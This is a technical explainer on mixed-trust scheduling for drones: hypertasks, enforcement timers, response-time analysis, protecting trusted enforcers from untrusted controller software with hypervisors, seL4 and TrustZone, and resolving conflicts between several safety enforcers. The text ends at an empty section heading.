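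A processor budget protects task 2. The operating system measures how much processor time each task uses and stops any task that reaches its limit for the period. If task 1 has a budget of 15 ms, it can take at most 15 ms from task 2 in each period, however long its loop runs.

The budget doesn't help task 1 finish and can delay it further, because the stopped computation resumes in the next period and may then send a command based on an old position. Nobody can force unverified code to run faster, so this fault needs a temporal enforcer.

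In the 2018 drone test, the slow Z3 checks caused the second fault. A budget alone would have stopped a slow check but left the drone flying on its previous command. The temporal enforcer made it hover instead. De Niz and colleagues built the temporal enforcer by extending a verified budget enforcer. They added a small reserve to the task's budget, and when the task's own share ran out, the operating system used the reserve to issue the hover command.

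If the default action runs only when a task exhausts its budget, it will never run for a task waiting for a message that never arrives, because waiting uses no processor time. The 2019 mixed-trust design uses elapsed time instead. The enforcement timer E starts when the task arrives, at the beginning of its period, and the hypertask runs if no checked output has come by the time E expires.

Budgets are now widely available, but few systems check that a set of budgets will work together. For *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors*, Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) read the source code of ten schedulers in four hypervisors. Apart from one that checks a fixed timetable, only Xen's RTDS scheduler tests whether the processor has enough capacity before it accepts a new budget. Xen's developers added that test in September 2026, and the latest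 release at the time of the survey did not include it. Linux has a scheduler with budgets and a similar test, and seL4 can also enforce budgets. Designers still have to calculate when to start a default action, because a test that only adds up processor shares doesn't determine this.

### Working back from the deadline

The calculation starts at the deadline. If a hypertask always finishes within 5 ms of its timer going off, and the command is due 50 ms after the task arrives, the timer can run for 45 ms. In general,

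Eᵢ = Dᵢ − rᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the deadline of task i and rᵢ is the worst-case response time of its hypertask. The response time runs from the moment the timer goes off to the moment the hypertask finishes. It can be longer than the hypertask's execution time, because another hypertask may be using the processor when the timer goes off.

Let Tᵢ be the period of task i, Gᵢ the processor time its guest task may use in each period, and Hᵢ the time its hypertask needs. For the two tasks on the drone, in milliseconds:

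| | Period and deadline | Guest time G | Hypertask time H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (priority) | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 100 | 30 | 3 |

G is an execution-time budget that the guest's scheduler enforces, so engineers don't have to prove that the controller never needs more time. If it does, the scheduler stops it and the hypertask takes over. Nothing enforces H, because de Niz and colleagues trust the hypertasks to keep to their stated execution times. Engineers must therefore determine the worst-case execution time of each hypertask, which is feasible for a few lines of code that send a hover command.

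Designers then have to check whether every hypertask finishes by its deadline, even if every guest task fails, and whether every guest task that stays within its budget finishes before its timer goes off. If the first check fails, the system is unsafe. If only the second fails, the drone is still safe but may hover when nothing is wrong. De Niz and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the guarantee for guest tasks ensures the system makes progress, so that a car, for example, doesn't brake constantly.

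### The response time of a hypertask

Hypertasks run one at a time, without interruption. This makes their code easier to verify, because engineers don't have to consider every way two routines might interleave. However, an urgent hypertask may have to wait for a less urgent one that has just started.

The latest time w at which hypertask i can start, counted from when its timer goes off, is the smallest solution of

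w = (longest H of any lower-priority task) + Σ (⌊w/Tⱼ⌋ + 1) Hⱼ,

where the sum covers the higher-priority tasks j. The brackets round down, so ⌊w/Tⱼ⌋ + 1 counts how often hypertask j can become ready before hypertask i starts. Because w is on both sides, a program starts with a low guess, puts it into the right-hand side and repeats until the value stops changing. The response time is then rᵢ = w + Hᵢ, since a hypertask that has started runs to its end.

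Task 1's hypertask may have to wait 3 ms for task 2's and then needs 2 ms, so r₁ = 5 ms. Task 2's hypertask has no lower-priority task to wait for, but it waits 2 ms for task 1's higher-priority hypertask and then runs for 3 ms, so r₂ is also 5 ms. The timers are therefore 45 ms for task 1 and 95 ms for task 2. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every hypertask runs in every period, although hypertasks normally stay idle.

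These equations come from research on the CAN bus, the network that connects the electronics in most cars. Like a hypertask, a message on the bus can't be interrupted once it has started. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) showed that an analysis published in 1994 was wrong. Carmakers had used tools based on the 1994 analysis to design the networks of millions of cars.

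The counterexample has three messages, A, B and C, in order of priority, each taking 1 ms to send. A repeats every 2.5 ms, and B and C every 3.5 ms with a deadline of 3.25 ms. The old analysis checked only the first C, which finishes after 3 ms. But a new A has to wait while that C is on the bus, and this delays the second C. The second C becomes ready at 3.5 ms and finishes at 7 ms, so it takes 3.5 ms and misses its deadline. The corrected method checks every repetition of a message within a busy stretch and takes the longest response time.

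For mixed-trust tasks, the first repetition is usually enough. If the guest task gets its processor time between two runs of its hypertask, no hypertask is waiting then, so the busy period has already ended. De Niz and colleagues kept the general equations to cover sets without guest tasks as well.

### The response time of a guest task

Any hypertask can interrupt a guest task, even the hypertask of a less important task, and so can any guest task with higher priority. Guest tasks with lower priority can't delay it.

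Under Liu and Layland's test, tasks always finish in time if those with shorter periods have higher priority and all of them together use at most about 69% of the processor. The example uses 67%, but that doesn't guarantee its tasks will finish in time. The test assumes that an urgent task can always interrupt a less urgent one, which isn't true of hypertasks, and that each task has its whole period to finish, whereas a guest task has to finish before its timer goes off.

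Suppose the processor becomes busy at the moment guest task i arrives. The task finishes at time f, the smallest solution of

f = Gᵢ + Σ ⌈f/Tⱼ⌉ Hⱼ + Σ max(Aⱼ, Bⱼ).

The first sum covers the lower-priority tasks, which contribute only their hypertasks, and the second covers the higher-priority ones. The brackets now round up. Each higher-priority task j contributes the larger of two amounts:

- Aⱼ = ⌈f/Tⱼ⌉ Gⱼ + ⌈(f − Eⱼ)/Tⱼ⌉ Hⱼ, if its guest task arrives at the start of the busy stretch
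- Bⱼ = ⌈f/Tⱼ⌉ Hⱼ + ⌈(f − Tⱼ + Eⱼ)/Tⱼ⌉ Gⱼ, if its hypertask does.

A negative count becomes zero.

For ordinary tasks, the worst case is that they all arrive at once. A mixed-trust task effectively arrives twice in each period, first as a guest task and again as a hypertask when E has elapsed. These two arrivals can't coincide, so the analysis has to consider both the case where the guest task arrives with the other tasks and the case where the hypertask does.

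Task 2 takes longest to finish when it arrives just as task 1's hypertask starts. The hypertask runs until 2 ms, and task 2 runs until 5 ms. Task 1's next period then begins and its guest task runs until 20 ms, so task 2 finishes its 30 ms of work at 47 ms. If both guest tasks arrive together instead, task 1 runs for 15 ms and task 2 finishes after 45 ms.

Task 1's guest has only task 2's hypertask to wait for, so its response time is 3 + 15 = 18 ms.

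The busy stretch may also begin before the guest task arrives, with the task's own hypertask from the previous period. For this case, the analysis adds Hᵢ to the finishing time and subtracts the Tᵢ − Eᵢ that passed before the guest task arrived. In the example, this gives shorter responses of 15 ms for task 1 and 45 ms for task 2. But De Niz and colleagues give a two-task example in which the response rises from 7 to 9 time units, because the task's own hypertask delays a more urgent task, whose work then continues into the next period.

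| | Hypertask response | Timer E | Guest response, own guest first | Guest response, own hypertask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 45 | 18 | 15 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 95 | 47 | 45 |

Both guest tasks finish well before their timers expire, so the task set is schedulable, meaning that every deadline is met whether or not the guest tasks behave correctly. If the flight controller needed task 1's command within 20 ms instead of 50 ms, the timer would be 15 ms, and the guest task, which can take 18 ms, could miss it.

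The figures don't include the time taken to switch between tasks. On a Raspberry Pi 3, stopping a task that had used up its budget took 26 microseconds on average and 43 at most, according to the extended version of the 2019 paper by de Niz and colleagues. Both are under 0.1% of the drone's period, but the true worst case could be longer than the measured maximum. The analysis also assumes a single processor core, and the Raspberry Pi ran with only one active. With several cores running, a hypertask may compete with other code for memory, and its worst-case execution time has to include any resulting delay.

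### What makes a set of tasks unschedulable

Lengthening one task's hypertask shortens the other tasks' timers and lengthens their guests' response times. De Niz and colleagues call this the double-accounting effect in their conference slides. Suppose task 2's hypertask took 16 ms instead of 3. Task 1's hypertask and guest might then each have to wait 16 ms, so task 1's timer would drop from 45 to 32 ms and its guest's response time would rise from 18 to 31 ms. The task set would just pass. If task 2's hypertask took 17 ms, the timer would be 31 ms and the response time 32 ms, so the set would fail with the processor only 81% busy.

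They measured how often such problems arise by generating random sets of tasks, 100,000 for each point on their graphs. By default, a set had ten tasks that together used 80% of the processor, with a tenth of each task's time going to its hypertask. The longest period was at most 100 times the shortest. They varied one of these settings at a time.

The share of schedulable sets began to fall when the tasks used just over 20% of the processor. It fell quickly as hypertasks took up more of each task's time. As the number of tasks grew, the share dropped roughly exponentially, reaching zero at about 115 tasks. When the researchers widened the range of periods, the share fell, rose and fell again. They attribute the first fall to an effect known from ordinary scheduling, which is worst when one period is about 1.4 times another.

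Most of the other losses occurred because a guest task with a short period may have to wait for the hypertasks of all the other tasks. The way the researchers generated the task sets made this problem severe. Each of the ten tasks used 8% of the processor, so its hypertask took 0.8% of its period. If a task's period was 100 times the shortest one allowed, its hypertask took 80% of the shortest period. A task with the shortest period could therefore hardly ever finish in time.

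Real hypertasks don't have to grow this way. Sending a hover command takes the same time whether the task repeats every 50 ms or every 5 s, and engineers keep hypertasks small so that they can verify them. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much load a drone's processor can handle. They are better evidence that every hypertask should be short compared with the shortest period in the system, even if its task has a long period.

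### Setting the timer earlier

The latest safe setting is Eᵢ = Dᵢ − rᵢ, but designers may choose an earlier one. De Niz, Andersson and colleagues call it a rule of thumb in *Mixed-Trust Scheduling*, an earlier version of the analysis. The latest setting gives each guest task as much time as possible, but it can lengthen the response times of lower-priority tasks. A late timer places a task's hypertask shortly before its next guest run, so a lower-priority task may have to wait for both in quick succession.

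The extended 2019 paper gives an algorithm that searches for all the timer values at once. It writes the response-time equations as constraints and sends them to a solver. As long as the tasks use less than 100% of the processor, the algorithm finds timers that pass the test if any exist. It looks only for timers that pass and doesn't factor in how far the machine travels before a default action goes out.

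### Aborting or deferring a late job

A job is one repetition of a task. When the timer goes off, the guest task's job may be half finished, and designers have to decide what happens to it.

The system can abort the job. The next period then starts a new computation from a fresh position, but the aborted code may have left a file half written or a lock held. De Niz and colleagues make the hypertask responsible for cleaning up. This adds trusted code and lengthens the hypertask, which leaves less time for every other task.

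Their own system instead suspends the job and lets it finish in the next period, while the hypertask only sends a temporary command such as hover. Nothing needs cleaning up, and a planner that was updating its map can complete the update. The disadvantage is that the late job uses time in the next period. If it takes the place of the next job, as under the Skip-Next strategy in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, and the system discards its result, the drone loses two commands to a single overrun instead of the one it would lose if the job were aborted.

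Neither aborting nor deferring helps a controller whose budget is too small. If task 1 always needs 18 ms and has a budget of 15 ms, aborting stops every job before it finishes. Deferring lets the jobs finish, but always too late to use their output. Either way, the drone hovers until someone raises the budget or speeds up the code.

In one recorded run, de Niz and colleagues set two guest tasks to run past their budgets of about 20 and 40 ms. The first task arrived 200.5 ms into the recording, and the scheduler stopped it 20 ms later. Its hypertask started 80 ms after the task arrived and ran for about 8 ms. The second task went through the same sequence, and its next job ran normally and finished in 10 ms.

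Neither a guest task nor the guest's scheduler can detect that a hypertask has interrupted the task, so the scheduler would count the hypertask's 8 ms against the task's budget. A task that is working correctly could then lose time because another task failed. To prevent this, the hypervisor logs when each hypertask starts and ends, and the scheduler subtracts that time before it stops a task.

### Why late commands are discarded

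A deferred job eventually produces a command, and a late velocity command can undo the enforcers' work. *Real-Time scheduling* notes that a late result is sometimes better than none, especially if the total delay is limited. That may be true for a video frame.

Suppose the drone is 3 m from the eastern fence, flying towards it at 5 m/s. The controller commands full speed east, and the logical enforcer approves the command for that position, but it misses its deadline. The temporal enforcer sends the hover command at 50 ms, and the drone starts to brake. At 60 ms the old command arrives and the drone speeds up again. If the system counts the old command as the second period's output, the temporal enforcer sends no default action in that period. If the controller then hangs, the next hover command may not come until 150 ms. By then the drone is about 2.25 m from the fence and needs 2.5 m to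 stop.

The logical enforcer correctly checked where the command would lead from the position it was given, but the hover command had since changed the drone's state. Because the enforcer checked R(s, a) for a state s that the drone had already left, the proof that the drone stays in the enforceable set no longer applies.

De Niz and colleagues therefore require exactly one output in every period, and they count a command from the guest task only if the task read the state, computed the command and sent it within that period. Their late-output prevention makes the guest task send its command and its completion signal in a single call. A small trusted routine in the guest's scheduler discards the whole call if it comes more than E after the job's arrival, so a late command can't reach the flight controller or switch off the next default action.

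### Almost two periods without a new command

Consecutive outputs can be almost 100 ms apart, even with one output in every 50 ms period. The guest task may send its command a few milliseconds after a period begins, whereas the default action goes out near the end. If the controller sends a command early in one period and then hangs, the next output is the default action near the end of the following period.

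De Niz and colleagues observed this gap when they deliberately crashed the guest's kernel. For their two tasks, which had periods of 1 s and 2 s, the first hypertasks after the crash ran 1.98 s and 3.98 s after the last guest jobs had arrived. They describe these gaps as expected, since the system still produced an output in every period.

The drone's earlier margin of 2.75 m allowed for only one period of flight before braking. With a gap of up to 100 ms, the drone can fly 0.5 m before braking instead of 0.25 m, so the margin has to be 3.0 m. This figure is also calculated from the example. The larger margin reduces the area in which the controller can send any command from 86% to 85% of the field.

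The logical enforcer has to use the larger margin for every command, because any command could be the last before the controller hangs. With the old margin, it would let the drone continue at full speed 2.8 m from the fence. If the controller then hung, the drone would be 2.3 m from the fence when the hover command arrived, and it would stop 20 cm outside.

Commands can be unevenly spaced even when the controller works correctly. Task 1 might respond almost at once in one period and after 18 ms in the next. The commands are then 68 ms apart, and the drone travels 34 cm between them. Holding each command until the end of the period would make the spacing regular, but it wouldn't reduce the margin. The drone would still fly for up to 100 ms between the position reading used for one command and the moment the next command took effect.

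An earlier timer reduces the margin. Task 1's guest needs at most 18 ms, so the designers could set its timer to 20 ms instead of 45, and both tasks would still pass the test. The default action would then go out within 25 ms of the start of the period, which would cut the longest gap to 75 ms and the margin to about 2.88 m. But the designers would give up nearly all the spare time that a slower controller might need later. For a drone at 5 m/s, saving 12 cm is probably not worth that. At 20 m/s the same change would save half a metre, though braking would then take 40 m.

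### Waiting longer before stepping in

A fixed timer triggers the default action whenever a command is late, even when waiting would be safe. For example, a drone flying at full speed towards a fence 50 m away starts to brake after a single missed deadline, although it could continue for 9.5 s before it had to brake.

Control engineers use weakly-hard requirements for systems that can tolerate some missed deadlines. These requirements limit the number of misses within a given window, for example to two in any ten periods. *REPOSE* (2026) applies the idea to security measures that take processor time from control tasks, and cites earlier work in which a machine's inertia determines how much delay it can tolerate. An untrusted controller may exceed the limit, so a trusted component still has to count the misses and intervene at the third in any ten periods.

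The waiting time can also depend on the machine's state. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), each controller has a certificate of the states in which it is safe, and the system tracks how long the current certificate will remain valid. If the certificate is about to expire and no replacement is ready, a terminal controller takes over while the machine is still in a state that this controller can handle. When the machine is far from the fence, such a system could ignore a brief delay that would make a fixed timer intervene.

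The proof assumes that a new certificate always arrives within some finite time and that the system samples the state at regular intervals. The trusted side would also need the current position and speed to calculate how much time was left, but a fixed timer works without them.

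## Protecting the enforcers from the software they check

The logical enforcer's proof and the timer calculation both assume that the enforcers run exactly as written. In the 2019 mixed-trust design, the untrusted controller shares a processor with both enforcers and runs under an unverified operating system. A bug or an intruder in that software could overwrite, delay or bypass an enforcer. Engineers therefore have to work out what the surrounding system must guarantee, and then find hardware and software that can guarantee it.

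### Five conditions on the commands

De Niz and colleagues list five conditions under which their mathematical model still describes the running system:

- Each task produces an output in every period. Otherwise the drone keeps flying on its last velocity command.
- It produces only one output per period. The model predicts where one action leads within 50 ms and doesn't allow for a second.
- The output comes from the logical enforcer or the temporal enforcer, so the flight controller receives no unchecked command.
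- A command from the logical enforcer is the result of reading the drone's state, computing the command and sending it, all within one period.
- The temporal enforcer starts when the timer E expires and finishes before the period ends.

In the extended version of the paper, de Niz and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient against an intruder who can change code, data and the order in which code runs, and who can suppress, delay or multiply actions. Bugs can have the same effects, so the proof covers them too. To show that each condition is necessary, they drop it and find a behaviour that the model doesn't describe. To show that the five are sufficient, they go through the intruder's options. For example, if the intruder deletes the controller's command, an enforcer still has to supply one.

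Part of the proof relies on defining a modified enforcer as no longer an enforcer, so any command it sends breaks the third condition. The proof therefore establishes what protection has to achieve, but engineers still have to build that protection. The conditions also don't cover the position reading, which the logical enforcer needs to judge a command.

### Modification and delay

Memory protection can stop the controller from changing the logical enforcer, but not from making it wait for a command. Reserving processor time for the enforcer would not solve this. If the hypervisor reserved 2 ms at a fixed point in every period and the controller had sent no command by then, the logical enforcer could only send some fixed action, which would in effect make it a temporal enforcer.

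The temporal enforcer can run without a command, but it needs protection from modification and delay. A modified temporal enforcer might send a full-speed command instead of a hover command, and a delayed one might send the hover command when the drone no longer has room to brake.

Moving the logical enforcer into the hypervisor would not solve the delay problem, and it would add to the code that has to be trusted there. Since nothing can interrupt a hypertask, a slow check there, like those in the 2018 drone test, would also delay every other hypertask.

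### Five protections and three domains

To meet the conditions, de Niz and colleagues require five protections:

- **Code and data:** untrusted software cannot change an enforcer's code or internal data.
- **Timing:** the temporal enforcer starts on time and gets the processor time it needs.
- **Sender:** the hypervisor can verify that a message came from the logical enforcer, whose own code and data are protected.
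- **Content:** nothing alters the checked command on its way from the logical enforcer.
- **Age:** the command comes from a computation within the current period.

Operating systems usually protect one task from another, but the protections for enforcers separate trusted from untrusted code within a single task. The researchers call this a mixed-trust task and place its parts in three protection domains.

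| Component | Protection domain | Where it runs | Memory protection | Protection from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Untrusted spatio-temporal | Guest system | Unverified, from the guest operating system | Unverified, from the guest's scheduler |
| Logical enforcer | Trusted spatial | Guest system | Trusted, from the hypervisor | Not guaranteed |
| Temporal enforcer | Trusted spatio-temporal | Hypervisor | Trusted, from the hypervisor | Trusted, from the hypervisor |

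The small routine that discards late commands is in the same domain as the logical enforcer. It runs inside the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor protects its memory. If the guest delays the routine, at worst a good command doesn't go out and the temporal enforcer then sends the default action.

The design uses uberXMHF, a small open-source hypervisor. The processor translates each guest memory address in two stages. The guest operating system controls the translation table for the first stage, and the hypervisor controls the table for the second, which the guest cannot change. The second table prevents the guest from accessing the memory that holds the hypertasks. Earlier work includes a formal proof of this isolation. Engineers can add trusted functions to uberXMHF as modules and verify each one separately, and de Niz and colleagues added their hypertask scheduler this way.

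### Starting, triggering and cancelling a hypertask

The trusted side must not depend on the untrusted side. This is hard because the two must cooperate in every period. The hypertask must track when the guest task's period began and whether a checked command has gone out.

At power-on, a secure start-up procedure gives the hypervisor control of the computer before any other software. The hypervisor starts the hypertasks from a table in its own storage, and the guest system starts the guest tasks from a separate table. The hypertasks run even if the guest system never starts. To align the periods, the guest's scheduler gets the start time of the next period from the hypervisor and starts its first job then, so the hypervisor doesn't need timing information from the guest.

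The enforcement timer, which triggers the hypertasks, is separate hardware from the timer the guest system uses to schedule its tasks. The hypervisor prevents the guest from accessing the enforcement timer. If the guest and the temporal enforcer shared a timer, a guest that reprogrammed or disabled it would also disable the enforcer.

After the logical enforcer approves or replaces a command, it sends a completion signal that cancels the hypertask for that period. If any program in the guest could send this signal, a faulty controller could cancel the default action without supplying a command. The hypervisor therefore checks that the signal came from the logical enforcer. The enforcer sends the command and the signal in a single call, so the signal cannot arrive without the command.

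If the signal is missing for any reason, the hypertask runs. An intruder who controls the guest system can therefore still stop the mission by making the drone hover until someone intervenes or the battery runs low, although the drone stays inside the fence.

In normal operation this takes little processor time. On a Raspberry Pi 3 running at 1,200 MHz, de Niz and colleagues measured an average of about 20 microseconds for starting a guest job, switching to it and suspending it when it finished, including the call that cancels the hypertask. That is 0.04% of the drone's period.

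### Crashing the guest kernel on purpose

To test whether the hypertasks are independent, de Niz and colleagues ran two tasks on a Raspberry Pi 3, with periods of 1 s and 2 s and hypertasks designed to run for 10 ms. No hypertask ran while the first task completed four normal periods and the second completed three. The second task's third job then signalled a low-priority helper task, which called the function that the Linux kernel uses to stop after an unrecoverable error.

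No guest task started or finished after that. The recording continued for about six seconds, during which the first hypertask ran six times and the second ran twice, each at its normal interval. The researchers warn that the slow serial connection they used for recording disturbed the timestamps somewhat.

This is good evidence that the hypertasks can run without the guest system. It is weaker evidence that they can resist an intruder, because a compromised kernel, unlike a crashed one, keeps running and can try to reach memory and devices. The design relies on the proof of memory isolation and the hypervisor's control of the devices to protect against that.

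### Real computers and a simulated drone

The same team tested the design on a drone application in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real onboard computers control a simulated aircraft. The mission controller ran on a Raspberry Pi 3 and sent velocity commands to a Pixhawk flight controller running PX4.

The researchers moved the driver for the serial link to the flight controller into the hypervisor. This matters as much as protecting the enforcers' memory, because a guest system that could write directly to the link could send commands the enforcers hadn't checked.

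The test included both brief and permanent failures, and the paper reports that the hypertask and the late-command routine prevented drone failures in both cases. It doesn't give the number of runs or how far the simulated drone travelled before it stopped. The test shows that the parts work together on real computers, but it cannot confirm a margin such as the 3 m calculated for the fenced drone.

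### A separate processor

Engineers can also run the enforcers on a separate processor. The controller then shares neither memory nor processor time with them, so there is no hypervisor to verify. This requires an extra board with its own power supply and connections, but the board can be light. The geofence filter for racing drones, for example, ran on a 10 g microcontroller.

The safety processor's connections are the weak point. Every command has to pass through it, because a second link from the untrusted controller to the flight controller would bypass it. It also needs a position reading that the untrusted controller cannot alter. Using a safety processor is probably the easiest arrangement to justify to a certifier for the fenced drone, whose enforcers need only a few lines of arithmetic.

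Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino's *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems* describes a hybrid safety kernel from the KARYON project on cooperating vehicles. The kernel can use a separate processor. Designers divide the system into a complex part and a simple part, and can guarantee the timing of only the simple part, which includes the kernel. The kernel checks whether data from the complex part is valid and on time, and uses fixed rules to set the performance level allowed for each function. For example, a car may follow another closely only while the validity score of its distance sensor is above 70, and must otherwise keep a larger gap.

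The rules mainly cover data quality, not where each command would take a drone, so a drone with such a kernel would still need a logical enforcer for the fence.

Casimiro and colleagues measured how long the kernel took to check 100 simple rules. The checks took about 6 ms on a processor built from programmable logic and at most 0.3 ms on an early Raspberry Pi. The 6 ms would take up 12% of the drone's period. These times are averages over 100 runs, so the worst case could be longer.

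The programmable chip also has room for a hardware observer, a circuit that monitors the processor's internal connections without slowing the software. It raises an alarm if the kernel misses its deadline or receives more messages than its designers allowed for. The Raspberry Pi in the experiment lacked the hardware for such an observer. The researchers also concede that nobody can guarantee a suitable response to an alarm, because the alarm means that one of the design's assumptions has failed.

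### Trusted execution environments

Many processors have a protected area for sensitive code, called a trusted execution environment. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the processor into a secure side and an ordinary side. It could protect an enforcer without an extra board, but Habeeb and Chen (2026), in *Ringmaster*, found few real-world systems that use it to keep a program running on time. Deployed systems mostly use it for secure start-up and cryptography. Habeeb and Chen suggest this is because the environments that are practical to program leave scheduling to the untrusted operating system, while those that guarantee processor time offer few services such as networking or file storage.

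Ringmaster is an attempt to provide both. A small trusted operating system schedules the protected programs and can interrupt Linux. A protected program that needs the network puts a request in a shared queue and continues without waiting for a reply. If Linux never replies, the program can still steer the drone through a device that Linux cannot reach.

Their definition of timeliness closely resembles a logical enforcer combined with a temporal one. A protected program has to send a valid message within a time limit, but the message comes from an untrusted source. If a valid message arrives in the first half of the time limit, the program must send it. Otherwise, it sends its own backup. With a limit of 50 ms, the drone's controller would have 25 ms to deliver a command.

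On a drone with a Raspberry Pi 4B, Ringmaster reduced data throughput by 0–3% compared with unprotected programs. It needs both a timer interrupt that Linux cannot block and separate control of devices, power and clock speed. Designers of hypertasks should also check that the guest system cannot control the clock speed. If the guest could halve it, a hypertask with a worst-case execution time of 2 ms might take 4 ms, and the timer would expire too late. Habeeb and Chen tested their software but did not prove it correct, and they leave delays caused by competition for memory to other work.

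Trusted code can also cause delays. On microcontrollers, security services often block all interrupts from the ordinary side so that malware cannot interfere while they run. The operating system there keeps time by counting regular timer interrupts, but the hardware can hold only one undelivered timer interrupt. If a service blocks 30 of them, the clock falls behind by 29 timer intervals. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, measured a loss of about 2.9 s while a service installed a 128 KB software update, and 0.2 s or slightly more while another checked 256 KB of memory.

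They propose that the secure side measure the elapsed time and correct the operating system's clock, timeouts and waiting tasks before it returns control. This restored normal control in their tests with an electric motor, but it cannot recover control periods that have already passed. In 2.9 s, the fenced drone would miss 58 commands and could fly 14.5 m. An enforcer must therefore be able to interrupt such services, or the drone should run them only on the ground.

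Designers must also decide what a protection mechanism does when it detects tampering. Stopping all software is secure but leaves the drone without commands. Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan (2025), in *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, present a hardware monitor for small microcontrollers that stops only the tasks that have broken the rules and lets the others continue. It adds 2.3% to memory and hardware use and does not slow the tasks. A drone would still need a default action to replace the commands of a stopped task.

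### A verified microkernel

De Niz and colleagues say that the mixed-trust design could use other verified kernels in place of uberXMHF if they meet the same requirements. The best-known candidate is seL4, a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines that leaves drivers, file systems and networking to separate processes. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification and that the kernel can enforce isolation between processes.

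A process on seL4 can use a device or communicate with another process only if it holds explicit permission. The untrusted controller could run under Linux in a virtual machine whose only channel is to the logical enforcer, and only trusted code would have permission to use the serial link. This would meet the condition that every output comes from an enforcer.

The temporal enforcer also needs guaranteed processor time. seL4 provides this in a version for mixed-criticality systems, where critical and less critical tasks share a processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft finished proving this version functionally correct on RISC-V processors in 2026, and the next step is to adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm.

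A proof of correctness doesn't bound how long the kernel takes. seL4 once had a worst-case timing analysis for older Arm processors, but Heiser reports that it went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. His group has recently re-established the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors. Designers who choose a current Arm processor need another way to obtain timing bounds.

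Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, also notes that nobody has verified the kernel's start-up code and that the proofs describe caches and memory-translation hardware only abstractly. Release 17.0.0 in 2026 fixed faults in unverified versions of the kernel and in code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation credits Anthropic with reporting a number of those faults.

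The kernel is free, but building a system on it takes rare expertise. Heiser says most successful projects have involved its creators or their former students. New frameworks such as LionsOS should make such systems easier to build. LionsOS can run existing Linux drivers in virtual machines, while hardware limits which memory each device can reach. Without that hardware, a device could overwrite an enforcer's memory even though no program could.

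### Restarting the software

Periodic restarts remove corrupted software instead of isolating it from trusted code. De Niz (2017), in *SEI CPS Projects*, describes a drone that restored its software from a clean snapshot every second during controlled flight. In simulation, the drone stayed stable in gentle manual flight but could crash in extreme manoeuvres.

The drone can measure its position and speed again after a restart, but not its next waypoint, so the system has to keep the waypoint in storage that corrupted software cannot change. The code that performs the restart needs the same protection. A prototype that restarted only one process kept its clean copy in the Linux kernel, which protected it from a compromised program but not from a compromised kernel.

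The drone is also unprotected between restarts. In one second, a corrupted controller could fly the fenced drone 5 m, twice its braking distance. De Niz and colleagues add that restart methods rely on attacks taking time to succeed and do not protect against bugs in unverified code. Restarts are therefore better used alongside enforcers than instead of them.

### More than one core

The published timing analysis assumes that only one core is active, so the guest system stops whenever a hypertask runs. With more cores active, guest code could keep running on another core and compete with the hypertask for memory. The guest might also send a command just as the hypertask sends the default action, so the hypervisor would need a way to let only one through.

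One solution is to reserve a core for the hypertasks. Mignerey and colleagues found that open-source embedded hypervisors support fixed assignments of cores, along with time windows, priorities and budgets. None implements the more elaborate research schemes, which drop less important tasks when a critical one overruns. Reserving one core of a four-core processor would set aside a quarter of its computing power for code that rarely runs, and the hypertasks would still share memory with the guest.

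The proofs for seL4 also apply to one core only. Its multicore version uses a single lock to keep the cores from changing kernel data at the same time. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Guangtao Zhu reports that this lock can add around 50% to the time of critical kernel operations. Running an independent kernel on each core avoids the lock, and Heiser says that verification of this design is in progress. A prototype from Riverside Research instead runs the kernel on one core and forwards requests from the other cores to it. Even a verified multicore kernel would not bound the delays from shared memory.

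## Combining several enforcers and coping with lost sensors

If a second drone shares the field, each drone must stay inside the fence and keep a minimum distance from the other. Engineers can write a logical enforcer for each requirement and verify each one separately. But both enforcers act on the same motors, and the actions they require may conflict.

### Two correct enforcers in conflict

Suppose the drones must stay at least 5 m apart. One hovers 0.5 m from the eastern fence. The other approaches from the west at a steady 3 m/s and is now 5.9 m away. To keep its distance, the hovering drone has to fly east until it matches the other's speed. At 5 m/s² this takes 0.6 s, during which the gap shrinks by 0.9 m to exactly 5 m. The hovering drone can therefore still meet the separation requirement if it accelerates at once, or the fence requirement if it continues to hover.

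Full acceleration to the east satisfies both enforcers for six periods. The drone is then flying at 1.5 m/s, 27.5 cm from the fence. The fence enforcer permits an eastward speed of at most 1.42 m/s at the end of the next period, but the separation enforcer requires at least 1.75 m/s. No command satisfies both, and moving north or south would increase the separation too slowly. These figures follow from the example and do not come from a published source.

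### Dropping the lowest-priority enforcer

The Software Engineering Institute's 2017 work resolves such conflicts with a ranking that the designers fix in advance. Andersson and colleagues give the algorithm, which runs once per period:

1. If the current state is enforceable for every enforcer and all of them permit the controller's command, send the command.
2. If the state is enforceable for all of them but the command is not permitted, look for another action that they all permit, and send that.
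3. If there is no such action, or the state is no longer enforceable for a lower-ranked enforcer, drop the lowest-ranked enforcer and start again with the original command.

When only the top enforcer is left, the ordinary rule for a single enforcer applies. In the example, if the fence enforcer ranks first, the algorithm drops the separation enforcer in the seventh period and the drone slows at the fence.

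Once an enforcer is dropped, the remaining enforcers check the controller's original command without it. So if the controller commands the drone to fly west, straight at the other drone, the fence enforcer lets the command through.

With three enforcers, one conflict can also disable an unrelated requirement. Suppose a height limit ranks third, behind the fence and separation. If the fence and separation conflict, the algorithm drops the height limit first, which doesn't resolve the conflict, and then drops separation. This leaves only the fence, although the height limit is compatible with it. Designers could avoid this by going down the ranking and keeping every enforcer that is compatible with those already kept.

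### Choosing the best permitted action

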